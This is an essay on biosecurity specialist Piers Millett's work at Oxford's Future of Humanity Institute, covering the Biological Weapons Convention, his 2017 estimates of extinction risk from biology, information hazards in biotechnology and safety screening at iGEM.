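# Piers Millett at the Future of Humanity Institute and effective altruism's approach to biological risk

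## How Millett came to the Future of Humanity Institute

Piers Millett is a specialist in biological security who worked for more than ten years on the international treaty against biological weapons. In 2016 he became a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford that studied how humanity might end and what people alive now could do to prevent it. In 2017 he and colleagues there wrote papers on how likely biological threats are to cause human extinction and how much it is worth paying to reduce that risk.

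FHI had close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and careers do the most good. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose interests include growing the movement, gave FHI the money to hire Millett. He later spoke at EA Global, the movement's conference series.

### The weapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, forbids its member states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. It contains no list of banned organisms. A state may keep a pathogen for vaccines, diagnosis or other peaceful work, but only in types and quantities that the work justifies. The convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. A small secretariat in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, organises the members' meetings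 and collects the declarations they exchange each year.

Millett worked for this treaty for over a decade, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Piers Millett*. He has a first degree in microbiology from Leeds and three more degrees from Bradford, including a doctorate in international relations, so he could understand both the science and the diplomacy.

Biographies disagree about Millett's rank in the unit. The World Economic Forum lists him as Deputy Head. *Piers Millett*, a profile from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank where he was a fellow, describes him as former Acting Head, as does the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that later appointed him to run a new organisation, has used both titles, Acting Head in a press release and Deputy Head on its project page, *International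 Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS)*. Millett was most likely the deputy and ran the unit for a time while the top post was vacant, since that is what "acting" usually means. But none of these biographies dates either title, so it would be a mistake to describe him simply as the former head.

After leaving the UN, Millett co-founded Biosecure Ltd, a consultancy. The Cipher Brief's *Piers Millet* [sic] describes the firm as working with governments, companies and international bodies to safeguard the "bio-economy", the industries that make things with biology. Millett also advised the World Health Organization (WHO) on research and development for public health emergencies, and was a founding member of the safety committee of iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. He continued the consulting and the iGEM work after taking up his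 fellowship at Oxford's FHI.

### What FHI was for

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, a futurist and donor to Oxford. Its first large project was on the ethics of human enhancement. Over the next decade it shifted its focus to catastrophic risks, especially artificial intelligence, the subject of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Sandberg, who joined the institute in 2006, describes existential risks in its closing report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), as the ways humanity could go prematurely extinct or lose its long-term potential. Losing that potential includes a world in which people survive but civilization never recovers.

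FHI gave existential risk such weight because of the view that the welfare of people in the distant future counts as much as that of people alive now. On this view, extinction is far worse than the deaths it causes, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. It can therefore be rational to spend a lot to reduce even a very small probability of extinction. People who reject this view, or who doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities, will find much of FHI's agenda strange. Sandberg reports that FHI and effective altruism influenced each other. FHI brought a concern with existential risk to the movement, which in turn led FHI to favour topics where its own work would make the greatest difference.

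Biology fitted this programme well. On its *Biosecurity Research Group* web page, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) argued that arms races or the spread of advanced bioweapons "could pose existential risks to humanity", while better medical countermeasures could greatly reduce those risks. FHI had also begun publishing on the subject before Millett arrived. In March 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie released a policy paper on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. They proposed handling decisions about the most worrying experiments through liability insurance, which would put a price on the danger to everybody else. This clever idea from economics shows what FHI was good at, but FHI had nobody who had spent years in intergovernmental negotiations about biology.

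Treaty officials usually ask whether a state is breaking the BWC, while FHI asked whether an event could end humanity. A government that hides a store of weaponised anthrax clearly breaches the BWC, yet anthrax hardly spreads from person to person and could not plausibly kill everyone. Natural pandemics and honest laboratory accidents break no treaty, but they concerned FHI if they could spread far enough and kill enough people. Intent settles the legal question, but FHI considered it only as one of the factors that make a very large disaster more or less likely.

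Many possible disasters are worse than an ordinary outbreak but fall short of extinction. In 2017 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre in Baltimore, gave a working definition for the worst of them. It defined a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) as the risk of a sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster, caused by a biological agent, that governments and the private sector together could not control. The agent may emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory or come from a deliberate attack. The definition requires great suffering and lasting damage to societies but sets no death toll, so people can disagree about which past epidemics would qualify. Any pandemic that threatened extinction would be a GCBR, but most GCBRs would leave billions of survivors and a fair chance of recovery, and so would not be existential risks. This distinction matters for Millett's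 work because there is far more evidence about large epidemics than about human extinction, which has never happened.

### The hire

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a secondary source, dates Millett's arrival to August 2016. This is consistent with the Future of Humanity Institute's own review of that year, in which it announced that it had hired its "first international policy specialist on biotechnology" and counted nine workshops, conferences and other events that Millett had attended since starting. One was the BWC's Eighth Review Conference that November, where he rejoined his former colleagues, now as a representative of a group concerned with extinction.

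Open Philanthropy supported Millett's hiring with its *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) biosecurity grant of £88,922 ($115,652). A larger general grant of £1,620,452 followed in March 2017, and Open Philanthropy treated the two as parts of one decision. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) added them together when it announced a gift of £1.7 million, and described Millett's job as leading its work on biosecurity. Little of the larger grant was for biology. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into reserves and spend the rest on junior staff.

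In explaining the grants, Open Philanthropy (2017) judged FHI's technical proficiency in biotechnology "somewhat limited", and worried that this could damage the institute's credibility or lead its researchers to miss important points. It also thought FHI had relatively little experience of policy analysis and advocacy. Millett addressed both concerns, and the funder called biosecurity expertise a "key staffing need". One question it planned to consider later was what Millett had produced at FHI.

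The quarterly updates for 2017 show Millett working mostly as a go-between at first. In the first quarter, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported, he briefed the WHO on which pathogens its research programme should prioritise, and supported planning for how Britain would govern biotechnology after leaving the European Union. He also worked on oversight of a biobank of samples from the Ebola epidemic. By the second quarter he was writing with Snyder-Beattie on the cost-effectiveness of reducing biological risk, and on what the *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017) called "the links between catastrophic biorisks and traditional biosecurity". He had outlined a publication on cost-efficiency within months of arriving.

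That autumn, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported that Millett was also raising existential and global catastrophic risks with biologists, including the Asia-Pacific Biosafety Association and synthetic biologists in Europe. This work may have mattered as much as the papers. Millett already knew these professional circles, and a philosopher from Oxford with the same message would have had a harder time getting a hearing. The updates do not record whether anyone changed their practice as a result.

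### The team and the wider field

FHI had announced that Millett would lead its biosecurity work, but the same autumn update describes Snyder-Beattie as "setting up a bigger team" for longer-term biosecurity. Snyder-Beattie was FHI's director of research, had co-written the insurance paper before Millett came, and represented FHI at a BWC meeting in Geneva in December 2017. He later moved into grantmaking, and Open Philanthropy named him as the investigator of a biosecurity grant to Harvard. Millett seems to have brought the policy expertise and the contacts, while Snyder-Beattie did much of the work of building the team.

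Others soon joined them. In September 2017 Gregory Lewis won £15,000 from EA Grants, an effective altruism fund, for research on biological risk with FHI, according to Timelines Wiki. Lewis and David Manheim later compiled a dataset of cases in which dangerous pathogens had escaped from laboratories or otherwise infected people through human error. Cassidy Nelson worked with Sandberg on a model of whether lone amateurs, disgruntled scientists or hostile governments pose the greatest danger as biotechnology spreads.

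Open Philanthropy was also backing much larger efforts outside Oxford. Its *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) grant, awarded that January, came to $16 million over three years, nearly 140 times the sum it gave FHI to hire Millett. It also gave NTI $1.9 million to counter global catastrophic biological risks, a project that brought in Jaime Yassif as a senior fellow and included work to strengthen the BWC. Millett was therefore one of several founders of this field, and FHI was among its smaller institutions. The comparison slightly overstates the gap, since FHI's grant covered one salary and the Johns Hopkins grant covered three years of a centre's operating costs, but FHI was clearly not the centre of the field by budget.

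FHI's closing report gives Millett even less prominence. Sandberg's section on biological risk describes an active team that dealt with policymakers, police and biotechnology enthusiasts, but does not list its members. Millett appears there once, in a footnote, as second of five authors of a 2019 paper on information hazards. The section omits the 2017 papers on extinction risk and cost-effectiveness. I can't conclude much from this about the value of the work.

 

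Sandberg warned that the report was neither unbiased nor complete. His notes elsewhere credit Millett as a co-author of *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. Still, someone who read only FHI's own history would hardly learn that Millett had worked there.

### Growth, freeze and closure

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy made its largest commitment to FHI. Sandberg puts it at £13.3 million and calls it the biggest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* grant page lists a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years, after several revisions. Part of the money depended on successful hiring. Biosecurity was one of the main purposes, alongside a training programme for young researchers and a group on the governance of AI, so the total gives little indication of how much the biology team could spend.

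At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff. Early in 2020 the biosafety team noticed reports of a new coronavirus and advised colleagues to prepare to work from home. That year the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring, even though FHI had millions of pounds in hand and a large part of the 2018 grant was unspent. Lead researchers left, junior ones followed, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

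Accounts differ on why FHI closed. Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and recalls that it took 308 emails to get one small, already approved grant into FHI's account. Timelines Wiki also connects the closure with controversy over Bostrom, who apologised in January 2023 for offensive remarks in an email from the 1990s. The freeze began about three years before that apology, so the controversy cannot have started the decline, though it may have made the institute harder to save.

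It is unclear when Millett left FHI. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (2020), a paper on emerging issues in biotechnology, lists him under the iGEM Foundation and Nelson under FHI, which suggests that Oxford was no longer his main base. Yet he was still a senior research fellow at FHI when NTI appointed him founding executive director of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). The announcement is undated but mentions a G7 meeting in Berlin that week, which points to 2022, when Germany chaired the G7.

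IBBIS is an international organisation that works with scientists, companies and governments to strengthen norms for safe and secure biology, and develops tools and incentives to help people follow them. NTI set it up as a project that would become an independent legal body. It focuses on how laboratories and firms behave day to day, while the BWC focuses on states and FHI focused on extinction.

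## The 2017 estimates of extinction risk from biology

Millett made most of his argument about extinction in two 2017 papers written with Snyder-Beattie. The main claim of the shorter one, *Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks*, is that human agency accounts for "the vast majority" of global catastrophic biological risk (quoted in Conn 2017, *The Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*). Millett and Snyder-Beattie also wanted a new community in which specialists in health security could work with people who study global catastrophes. Millett already had ties to both groups.

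Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, explain why a natural disease would probably not cause human extinction. It would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and spread despite detection and treatment. Evolution may also select against such a disease, because a germ that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread. Some diseases come close to having one of the necessary traits. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, and the 1918 flu reached almost every community on Earth. No known disease combines all the worst traits, but biotechnology might make one that does.

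Later work supports the first half of this argument. Snyder-Beattie and other colleagues estimated from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that all natural causes together have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that figure in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), along with the objection that our ancestors' survival is weak evidence of how fragile modern civilization is. They know of no credible work that describes a plausible path to extinction through a natural pandemic alone.

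Extinction from an engineered disease would also require somebody both willing and able to build it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to make a weapon that could end humanity, though they thought a state might be tempted to make one as a deterrent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted human extinction and sought biological weapons to cause it, but lacked the skill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that this skill will become easier to acquire.

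### A scale from incidents to extinction

The paper sorts biological threats into six overlapping levels of severity: incidents, events, disasters, crises, global catastrophes and extinction. The numbers for the lower levels come from historical records. One risk analysis listed 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, most of which hurt few people or nobody. Based on these figures, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one incident a year, with up to tens of deaths.

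They based their estimates for larger attacks on the history of biological warfare. States used biological weapons, or may have used them, 18 times between 1915 and 2000, or about a 20% chance a year. They halved this because most of the cases came before the Biological Weapons Convention, and many during world wars. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns caused 330 casualties on average, but one led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. So they put the annual chance of an "event", with tens to thousands of deaths, at 10%, and of a "disaster", with thousands to tens of thousands, at 1%.

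"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills 100 million people. No biological attack has come anywhere near that toll, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie could not estimate the risk of extinction directly from past attacks and had to find other methods.

### Three ways to guess the risk

In a survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, participants estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction were 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie rightly considered these answers subjective and probably unreliable. The limit of 1 in 870,000 a year implies a risk of about 0.01% by 2100 from all natural causes combined, so the participants' figure for natural pandemics alone was nearly five times too high, unless modern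 life has made us much more vulnerable. Millett and Snyder-Beattie nevertheless used 0.05% as the low end of their range for bioweapons.

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated that American experiments on potential pandemic pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year of accidentally causing a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of such research. That gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year.

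They assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end humanity or permanently destroy civilization, which gives an extinction risk of 1.6 × 10^-8 to 8 × 10^-7 a year. They call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary" and very conservative. It is a guess, and the estimated risk is proportional to it, so assuming 1 in 100 would make the risk a hundred times higher.

Under a power law, attacks that are ten times as deadly are always rarer by the same factor, whether the step is from 10 deaths to 100 or from 10 million to 100 million. The share of attacks that kill at least *x* people is *x*^-a, where *a* is a constant fitted to past data. Earlier researchers had put *a* at about 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, so attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Because the number of deaths grows faster than the odds shrink, most of the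 expected deaths come from a few enormous attacks.

The share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is then (5 × 10^9)^-0.5, or 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and guessed that a tenth of those killing more than 5 billion would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 × 10^-6 a year. For war, *a* is 0.41, so about 1 war in 10,000 would kill that many. They assumed a new war every two years, attributed a tenth of wars that large to biological weapons, and again guessed that a tenth of those would end in extinction. That gives a risk of 5 × 10^-7 a year.

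The formula for terrorism treats every attack as having at least one victim, but only one of the 42 terrorist incidents behind the figure of "one attack a year" was fatal, the anthrax letters of 2001. Counting only fatal attacks would cut the estimate about fortyfold. The paper also conflates casualties with deaths. Its example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is Aum Shinrikyo's use of nerve gas, which injured thousands but killed fewer than thirty people.

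Still, Millett and Snyder-Beattie have a good reason to call their historical models conservative. Past data leave out what they regard as the main source of future danger, technology that would let many more people build advanced weapons. I don't think anyone can say whether this omission outweighs the errors that make the estimates too high. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that all of their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

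### What a year of life costs

The paper then compares the value of preventing extinction with that of preventing smaller attacks. The cost of saving one year of life is C/(N × L × R), where C is the money spent, N is the number of attacks expected in a century, L is the life-years lost in each, and R is the fraction of the risk that the money removes.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie set the cost, C, at $250 billion, roughly what it would cost to bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. The World Bank had estimated that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, so they set the reduction in risk, R, at 20% for ordinary attacks. They set it at only 1% for extinction, because anyone who designed such a disease would probably design it to defeat medicine.

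Extinction differs most in L, the number of life-years lost. If 10 billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, extinction would mean the loss of about 10^16 life-years, compared with 50 for an ordinary death.

For the largest disaster, which is expected once a century and kills 100,000 people, the spending saves 1 × 100,000 × 50 × 20%, or 1 million life-years, at $250,000 each. For extinction through terrorism, at 1.4 × 10^-4 a century, it saves 1.4 × 10^-4 × 10^16 × 1%, or 14 billion life-years, at about $18 each.

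| Threat | Expected number in a century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | $25 million–$250 million |
| Events | 10 | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disasters | 1 | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, survey | 0.0005–0.02 | $0.125–$5 |
| Extinction, pathogen research | 1.6 × 10^-6–8 × 10^-5 | $31–$1,600 |
| Extinction, power laws | 5 × 10^-5–1.4 × 10^-4 | $18–$50 |

The paper gives no break-even point, but the formula implies one. Preventing extinction costs more than $250,000 per life-year only if N is below 10^-8, a chance of one in 100 million per century. The lowest estimate in the table is 160 times higher than that. So the ranking can hold even if the risk estimates are far too high, provided one accepts the figure of 10^16 life-years.

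The comparison skips crises and global catastrophes, though, which are the threats most governments would want to know about. The paper's inputs allow a rough estimate. Suppose that the pandemics in the pathogen-research model kill 4 million to 80 million people, which was Gryphon's range for an escaped flu virus, and that better health systems prevent 20% of them. The cost is then between about $390 and $390,000 per life-year, not counting future generations. Reducing extinction risk is usually still more cost-effective if future lives aren't discounted, but by a much smaller margin than when compared with preventing a few anthrax letters.

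### Discounting the future

Because most policymakers answer to people alive now, Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated the calculation with a discount rate, which counts each future year for a little less than the one before. At 1% a year, 10 billion life-years annually forever are worth only 10^12 life-years today, one ten-thousandth of the original figure.

On the survey's risk figures, preventing extinction now costs $770 to $30,000 per life-year at a 1% rate and $1,300 to $52,000 at 5%. Both ranges are still below the $100,000 that rich countries typically consider reasonable for a year of healthy life, but the costs on the other two models are above it. The power-law model gives $110,000 to $310,000 at 1% and $190,000 to $500,000 at 5%, and the pathogen-research model gives $190,000 to $9.7 million at 1% and $330,000 to $16 million at 5%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that ordinary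 health care is better value on these two models.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that preventing extinction is still a better target than preventing small attacks. That claim is too strong for the pathogen-research model, whose upper figure of $16 million is well above the undiscounted cost of preventing disasters. Discounting would raise the cost for disasters too, but not by enough to close the gap.

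Millett and Snyder-Beattie also understate their case in one place. They write that prevention is cost-effective in the near term if the risk exceeds 0.0001 a year, but a risk of only about 0.000005 a year, the bottom of the survey range, still passes the $100,000 test.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the 10^16 life-years exist only if humanity also survives every other threat. Saving people from a plague is worth less if a nuclear war is likely to kill their grandchildren. The paper does not account for this background risk.

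Suppose that the total risk of extinction is 20% a century, which Thorstad considers close to what many effective altruists believe. Humanity can then expect to last about five more centuries. With 10^12 life-years in each, the future holds 5 × 10^12 life-years, so every cost in the paper should be 2,000 times higher. At a total risk of 1% a century, humanity can expect about a hundred centuries, and costs should be 100 times higher. Thorstad's results, for spending that reduces the risk in this century only, are:

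| Risk model | Original cost | Total risk 20% a century | Total risk 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125–$5 | $250–$1,000 | $13–$50 |
| Pathogen research | $31–$1,600 | $60,000–$3.1 million | $3,000–$150,000 |
| Power laws | $18–$50 | $35,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

His survey row contains two slips, neither of which helps the paper. He copied the paper's 0.0005 as 0.005, so the upper figures should be $10,000 and $500. A biological risk of 2% also cannot be part of a total risk of 1%, so the $13 is too low.

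Thorstad's benchmark is the best global health charities, which he estimates save a life-year for $50 to $200. Almost none of the estimates in the table are competitive with that. But many are still below the $100,000 standard for health care in rich countries, and nearly all are below the $250,000 or more that it costs to prevent small attacks. So I think his correction seriously weakens the case for giving to biosecurity instead of global health, but has much less effect on the paper's advice on how to divide a biosecurity budget.

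Effective altruists usually reply that the risk need not stay constant, because humanity may be in a "time of perils" that will end once better technology or settlements in space make it safe. Suppose that the risk is 10% a century for three centuries and then almost zero. Cutting biological risk from 1% to 0.99% this century would then reduce the overall chance of extinction by about 0.008 percentage points, compared with the 0.01 that the paper would count. Even a 10% chance of reaching safety would raise the paper's cost estimates only about tenfold. Thorstad grants that his objection has less force in such a world, but he doubts that we live in one, and evidence about diseases can't settle whether we do.

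Thorstad also thinks that effective altruists overstate biological risk and have too little evidence for such large claims. Some other sceptics argue that a lone attacker could cause only a local outbreak, because an attack needs a large and sophisticated system to release the agent. They say this is why the Soviet Union made anthrax and smallpox by the ton. This argument works for anthrax, but a contagious disease needs only a few first victims. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe two such pandemics. A "wildfire" pandemic spreads too fast for food, water and power supplies to keep running, and a "stealth" pandemic infects most people before anyone falls ill.

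In the cost formula, spending also always reduces risk, but R could be negative for some projects because research meant to protect people can itself create danger. The anthrax in the 2001 letters came from an American defence laboratory. Defenders of biosecurity work within effective altruism largely agree about this danger, and say that they oppose such research and fund other things.

### Later estimates

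Most estimates since 2017 have been much higher than those from the paper's historical models. In a 2020 book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins compare this with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of "extremely low" and conclude that nobody can give a robust figure.

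Snyder-Beattie's own estimate is now close to Ord's. In August 2025, as head of biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he put the chance of a biological catastrophe ending humanity in our lifetimes at 1% to 3%. The low end of that range is about seventy times the highest power-law figure for a century. If the risk were 2%, preventing extinction would cost about $1,300 per life-year with a 5% discount rate, which easily passes the paper's near-term test.

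Snyder-Beattie's reasons mostly concern technology that the 2017 calculations left out. One is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and he estimated a more than 10% chance of catastrophe if somebody released them. Another is AI. Wiblin suggested that it might one day let a few dozen people do weapons work that once took thousands, and Snyder-Beattie agreed that this was troubling. These are an expert's judgements, so they are more like the 2008 survey than the models based on past attacks. They also come from someone whose job is to fund work on the problem, though he presumably chose the job because he believed them.

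There is more evidence about the risk of smaller disasters. In the same interview, Snyder-Beattie cited an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that there is a 50% chance of another pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years.

### What the paper proposed

Because their estimates were so uncertain, Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted more research before anyone spent large sums. They suggested studying past epidemics and species that disease had wiped out, and having teams play attackers. Snyder-Beattie presented the paper that December at a Biological Weapons Convention meeting in Geneva, in a session Millett chaired, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017).

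They also wanted cheap plans for the worst case, when a country might have to put much of its economy into fighting a disease. They suggested paying power and sanitation workers to avoid catching flu for a year while still doing their jobs, as a small test of how to protect essential workers. They also suggested favouring tests and treatments that do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as vaccine templates that scientists could quickly adapt, or genetic sequencing that could detect an unknown germ before anyone had symptoms.

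Snyder-Beattie still works along these lines, but he now relies less on medicine in the early stages. He told Wiblin that even a vaccine developed in 100 days could come too late. His plan starts with reusable masks that cost about $10 and keep for 20 years, and with vapours that kill germs in indoor air. Donors could buy masks for 30 million essential workers for $300 million or less. This would probably reduce extinction risk more per dollar than the general health improvements in the 2017 calculation, because masks work against airborne germs even if the germs were designed to evade vaccines.

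Strengthening the BWC was the proposal closest to Millett's career. In 2017 the convention's support unit had three people and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued that increasing the number of people working to control biological weapons "by several orders of magnitude" would still cost far less than improving the world's health systems.

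The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) records that member states raised the unit's staff from three to four at their 2022 review conference. Slightly more people may work there in practice, since the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five of the unit's officers and an intern who helped to run that meeting.

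Even the fourth post runs only to 2027, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which includes a proposal to make it permanent and add three more, for a total of seven. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block the whole package. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions, although by late August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on over 90% of the text. The group's last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026, and any recommendations would go to the review conference in 2027.

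## Dangerous knowledge, student biology and advice to government

Most rules on biological security control materials. They set out who may keep a dangerous germ, how they must store it and where they may send it. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue that the greater danger increasingly lies in information. They use Bostrom's term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Four of the five authors worked at FHI, and the fifth, Gigi Gronvall, worked at Johns Hopkins.

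A government can't list dangerous facts as easily as it can list dangerous organisms and license the laboratories that hold them. Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same finding could help one person treat a disease and another cause one. New results also tend to build on work that is already public, so there is rarely a single secret to protect. At the time, American policy on dual-use research covered only seven types of experiment with certain listed organisms. With clear boundaries, scientists know what the rules require, but Lewis and colleagues found it easy to imagine hazardous work outside them.

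The danger also depends on who is likely to misuse the information. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated states, publishing an easily discovered fact gives them little, since they probably know it already. Publishing it may matter more if there are many unskilled attackers, most of whom could not discover it alone. Scientists also have reasons to share what they find, since universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished papers and funders increasingly require open data.

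### Who decided, and when

In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people feared that somebody could make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics thought the paper only endangered the public. Other researchers at the same institution said the result was predictable and nobody should have done the experiment. But the paper prompted work on smallpox drugs, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

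The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus contagious in a mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar conclusion by another method. The US government had funded the work, but its biosecurity advisers considered the hazard only after the scientists had submitted their papers to journals, and then recommended against publication. By then Fouchier had announced the main result. Settling what to do next took a research moratorium and many meetings between governments, the WHO and scientists. The United States later began to vet such proposals before funding them.

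Supporters of the flu research said health agencies needed to know which mutations to watch for. Lewis and colleagues stress how deadly H5N1 could be, but they miscalculate the death rate among confirmed human cases as 58%. The figures they report, 454 deaths among 860 cases, give 53%.

In 2013 researchers who had discovered what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin, type H, asked a journal to let them publish without the genetic sequence. The journal agreed because no antitoxin seemed to work. Withholding the sequence also limited the number of laboratories that could look for a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

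Lewis and colleagues regard this as too cautious. Tessa Alexanian, who worked with Millett on safety at iGEM, was more favourable. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tessa Alexanian and Janvi Ahuja on Synthethic Biology and GCBRs*, she praised the discoverers for warning the world while offering the sequence privately to anyone developing an antitoxin. Their plan was reasonable given what they believed, but they were mistaken, and the secrecy made it harder for others to discover the mistake.

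### Three recommendations

The first recommendation is to anticipate hazards before the work begins. Once a result exists, arguing publicly about suppressing it shows attackers which result experts fear most. Lewis and colleagues suggest asking how much a project would add to what is already available, and whether it would supply the hardest missing piece of a larger puzzle. Reviewers should also consider whether cheaper technology will soon make the information easier to use. If they are unsure how dangerous the information is, they should usually be more careful, because underestimating a severe hazard does more harm than overestimating it.

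The second is to weigh how much the information would help good and bad actors. For botulinum toxin H, Lewis and colleagues thought the worst case was a new weapon of terror, since even states had struggled to spread toxins widely. That favoured at least limited disclosure. A vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilization, so the mousepox paper needed a much stronger justification. Lewis and colleagues give no formula for this comparison, so people who agree on the facts could still disagree about the answer.

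The third is to disclose information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. A journal might verify who receives the sensitive details, or authors might publish a finding without pointing out how someone could misuse it. Bird flu is a harder case because Lewis and colleagues also count nature as a possible "bad actor". Publishing could help a terrorist, but secrecy could make it harder for health agencies to spot a natural pandemic.

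### The objection to secrecy

The paper includes the main argument against its own approach. Rob Carlson, who writes on biotechnology, warned in 2003 that censorship would drive worrying research underground. If only a few people can examine a claimed danger, they may miss an error or fail to find a remedy, and well-meaning scientists may repeat a dangerous experiment because nobody warned them.

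One reply is that a journal can later reverse a decision to withhold a detail but not a decision to publish it. Another is that there are many options between full publication and silence. Deciding early also lets more people take part, because a funding panel can debate a proposal before anyone has a dangerous result to protect. These replies justify some temporary secrecy but do not settle who should have the authority to impose it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* calls for better procedures without naming a decision-maker.

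On the same podcast, Janvi Ahuja, a biosecurity researcher at FHI, described a problem with leaving the choice to each scientist, known as the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each take an action whose value is uncertain, only one of them has to go ahead, so the most optimistic scientist may publish even if everyone else thinks it unwise. Alexanian advised scientists to ask one or two people they trust first. That should prevent some rash decisions, but confidants chosen by the scientist are still insiders, and the botulinum researchers were wrong even though their editors had agreed with them.

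Alexanian also thought young biologists in effective altruism worried too much, and that some agonised over unlikely ways to misuse plainly defensive work. She wanted a simple test that would let most of them carry on, then check again before publishing.

### Safety checks at iGEM

At iGEM, Millett could try out rules on thousands of young scientists. The competition grew from 5 teams in 2004 to 353 teams and 6,375 participants in 2019, according to Bao, in *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*. iGEM (2017) listed Millett as its Director of Safety and gave his affiliation as the Wilson Center, so his iGEM work was at most partly an FHI project. He later became a vice president of iGEM. His work built on earlier efforts there. The safety committee dates to 2007 and the first formal screening process to 2011, according to a history on iGEM's blog.

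Every team assesses its own risks. iGEM's *Safety and Security Hub* (2019) required teams to submit a first safety form by late June and a final one, signed by the scientist in charge, by mid-September. Teams could freely use the organisms and genetic parts on a "White List" but needed the safety committee's approval before using anything else. iGEM's *Safety Rules* (2019) also required this approval before experiments on vertebrates.

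*The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, an article about iGEM's experience, describes who checks the answers. One company uses software to look for hazardous genetic parts, and certified risk professionals from another company review every project. Serious concerns go to the safety committee, whose volunteers include current and former regulators from around the world. The committee can help a team make its project safer, but teams that fall short may be disqualified or reported to their universities. iGEM says that breaking the rules on animals is one of the most common reasons for disqualification.

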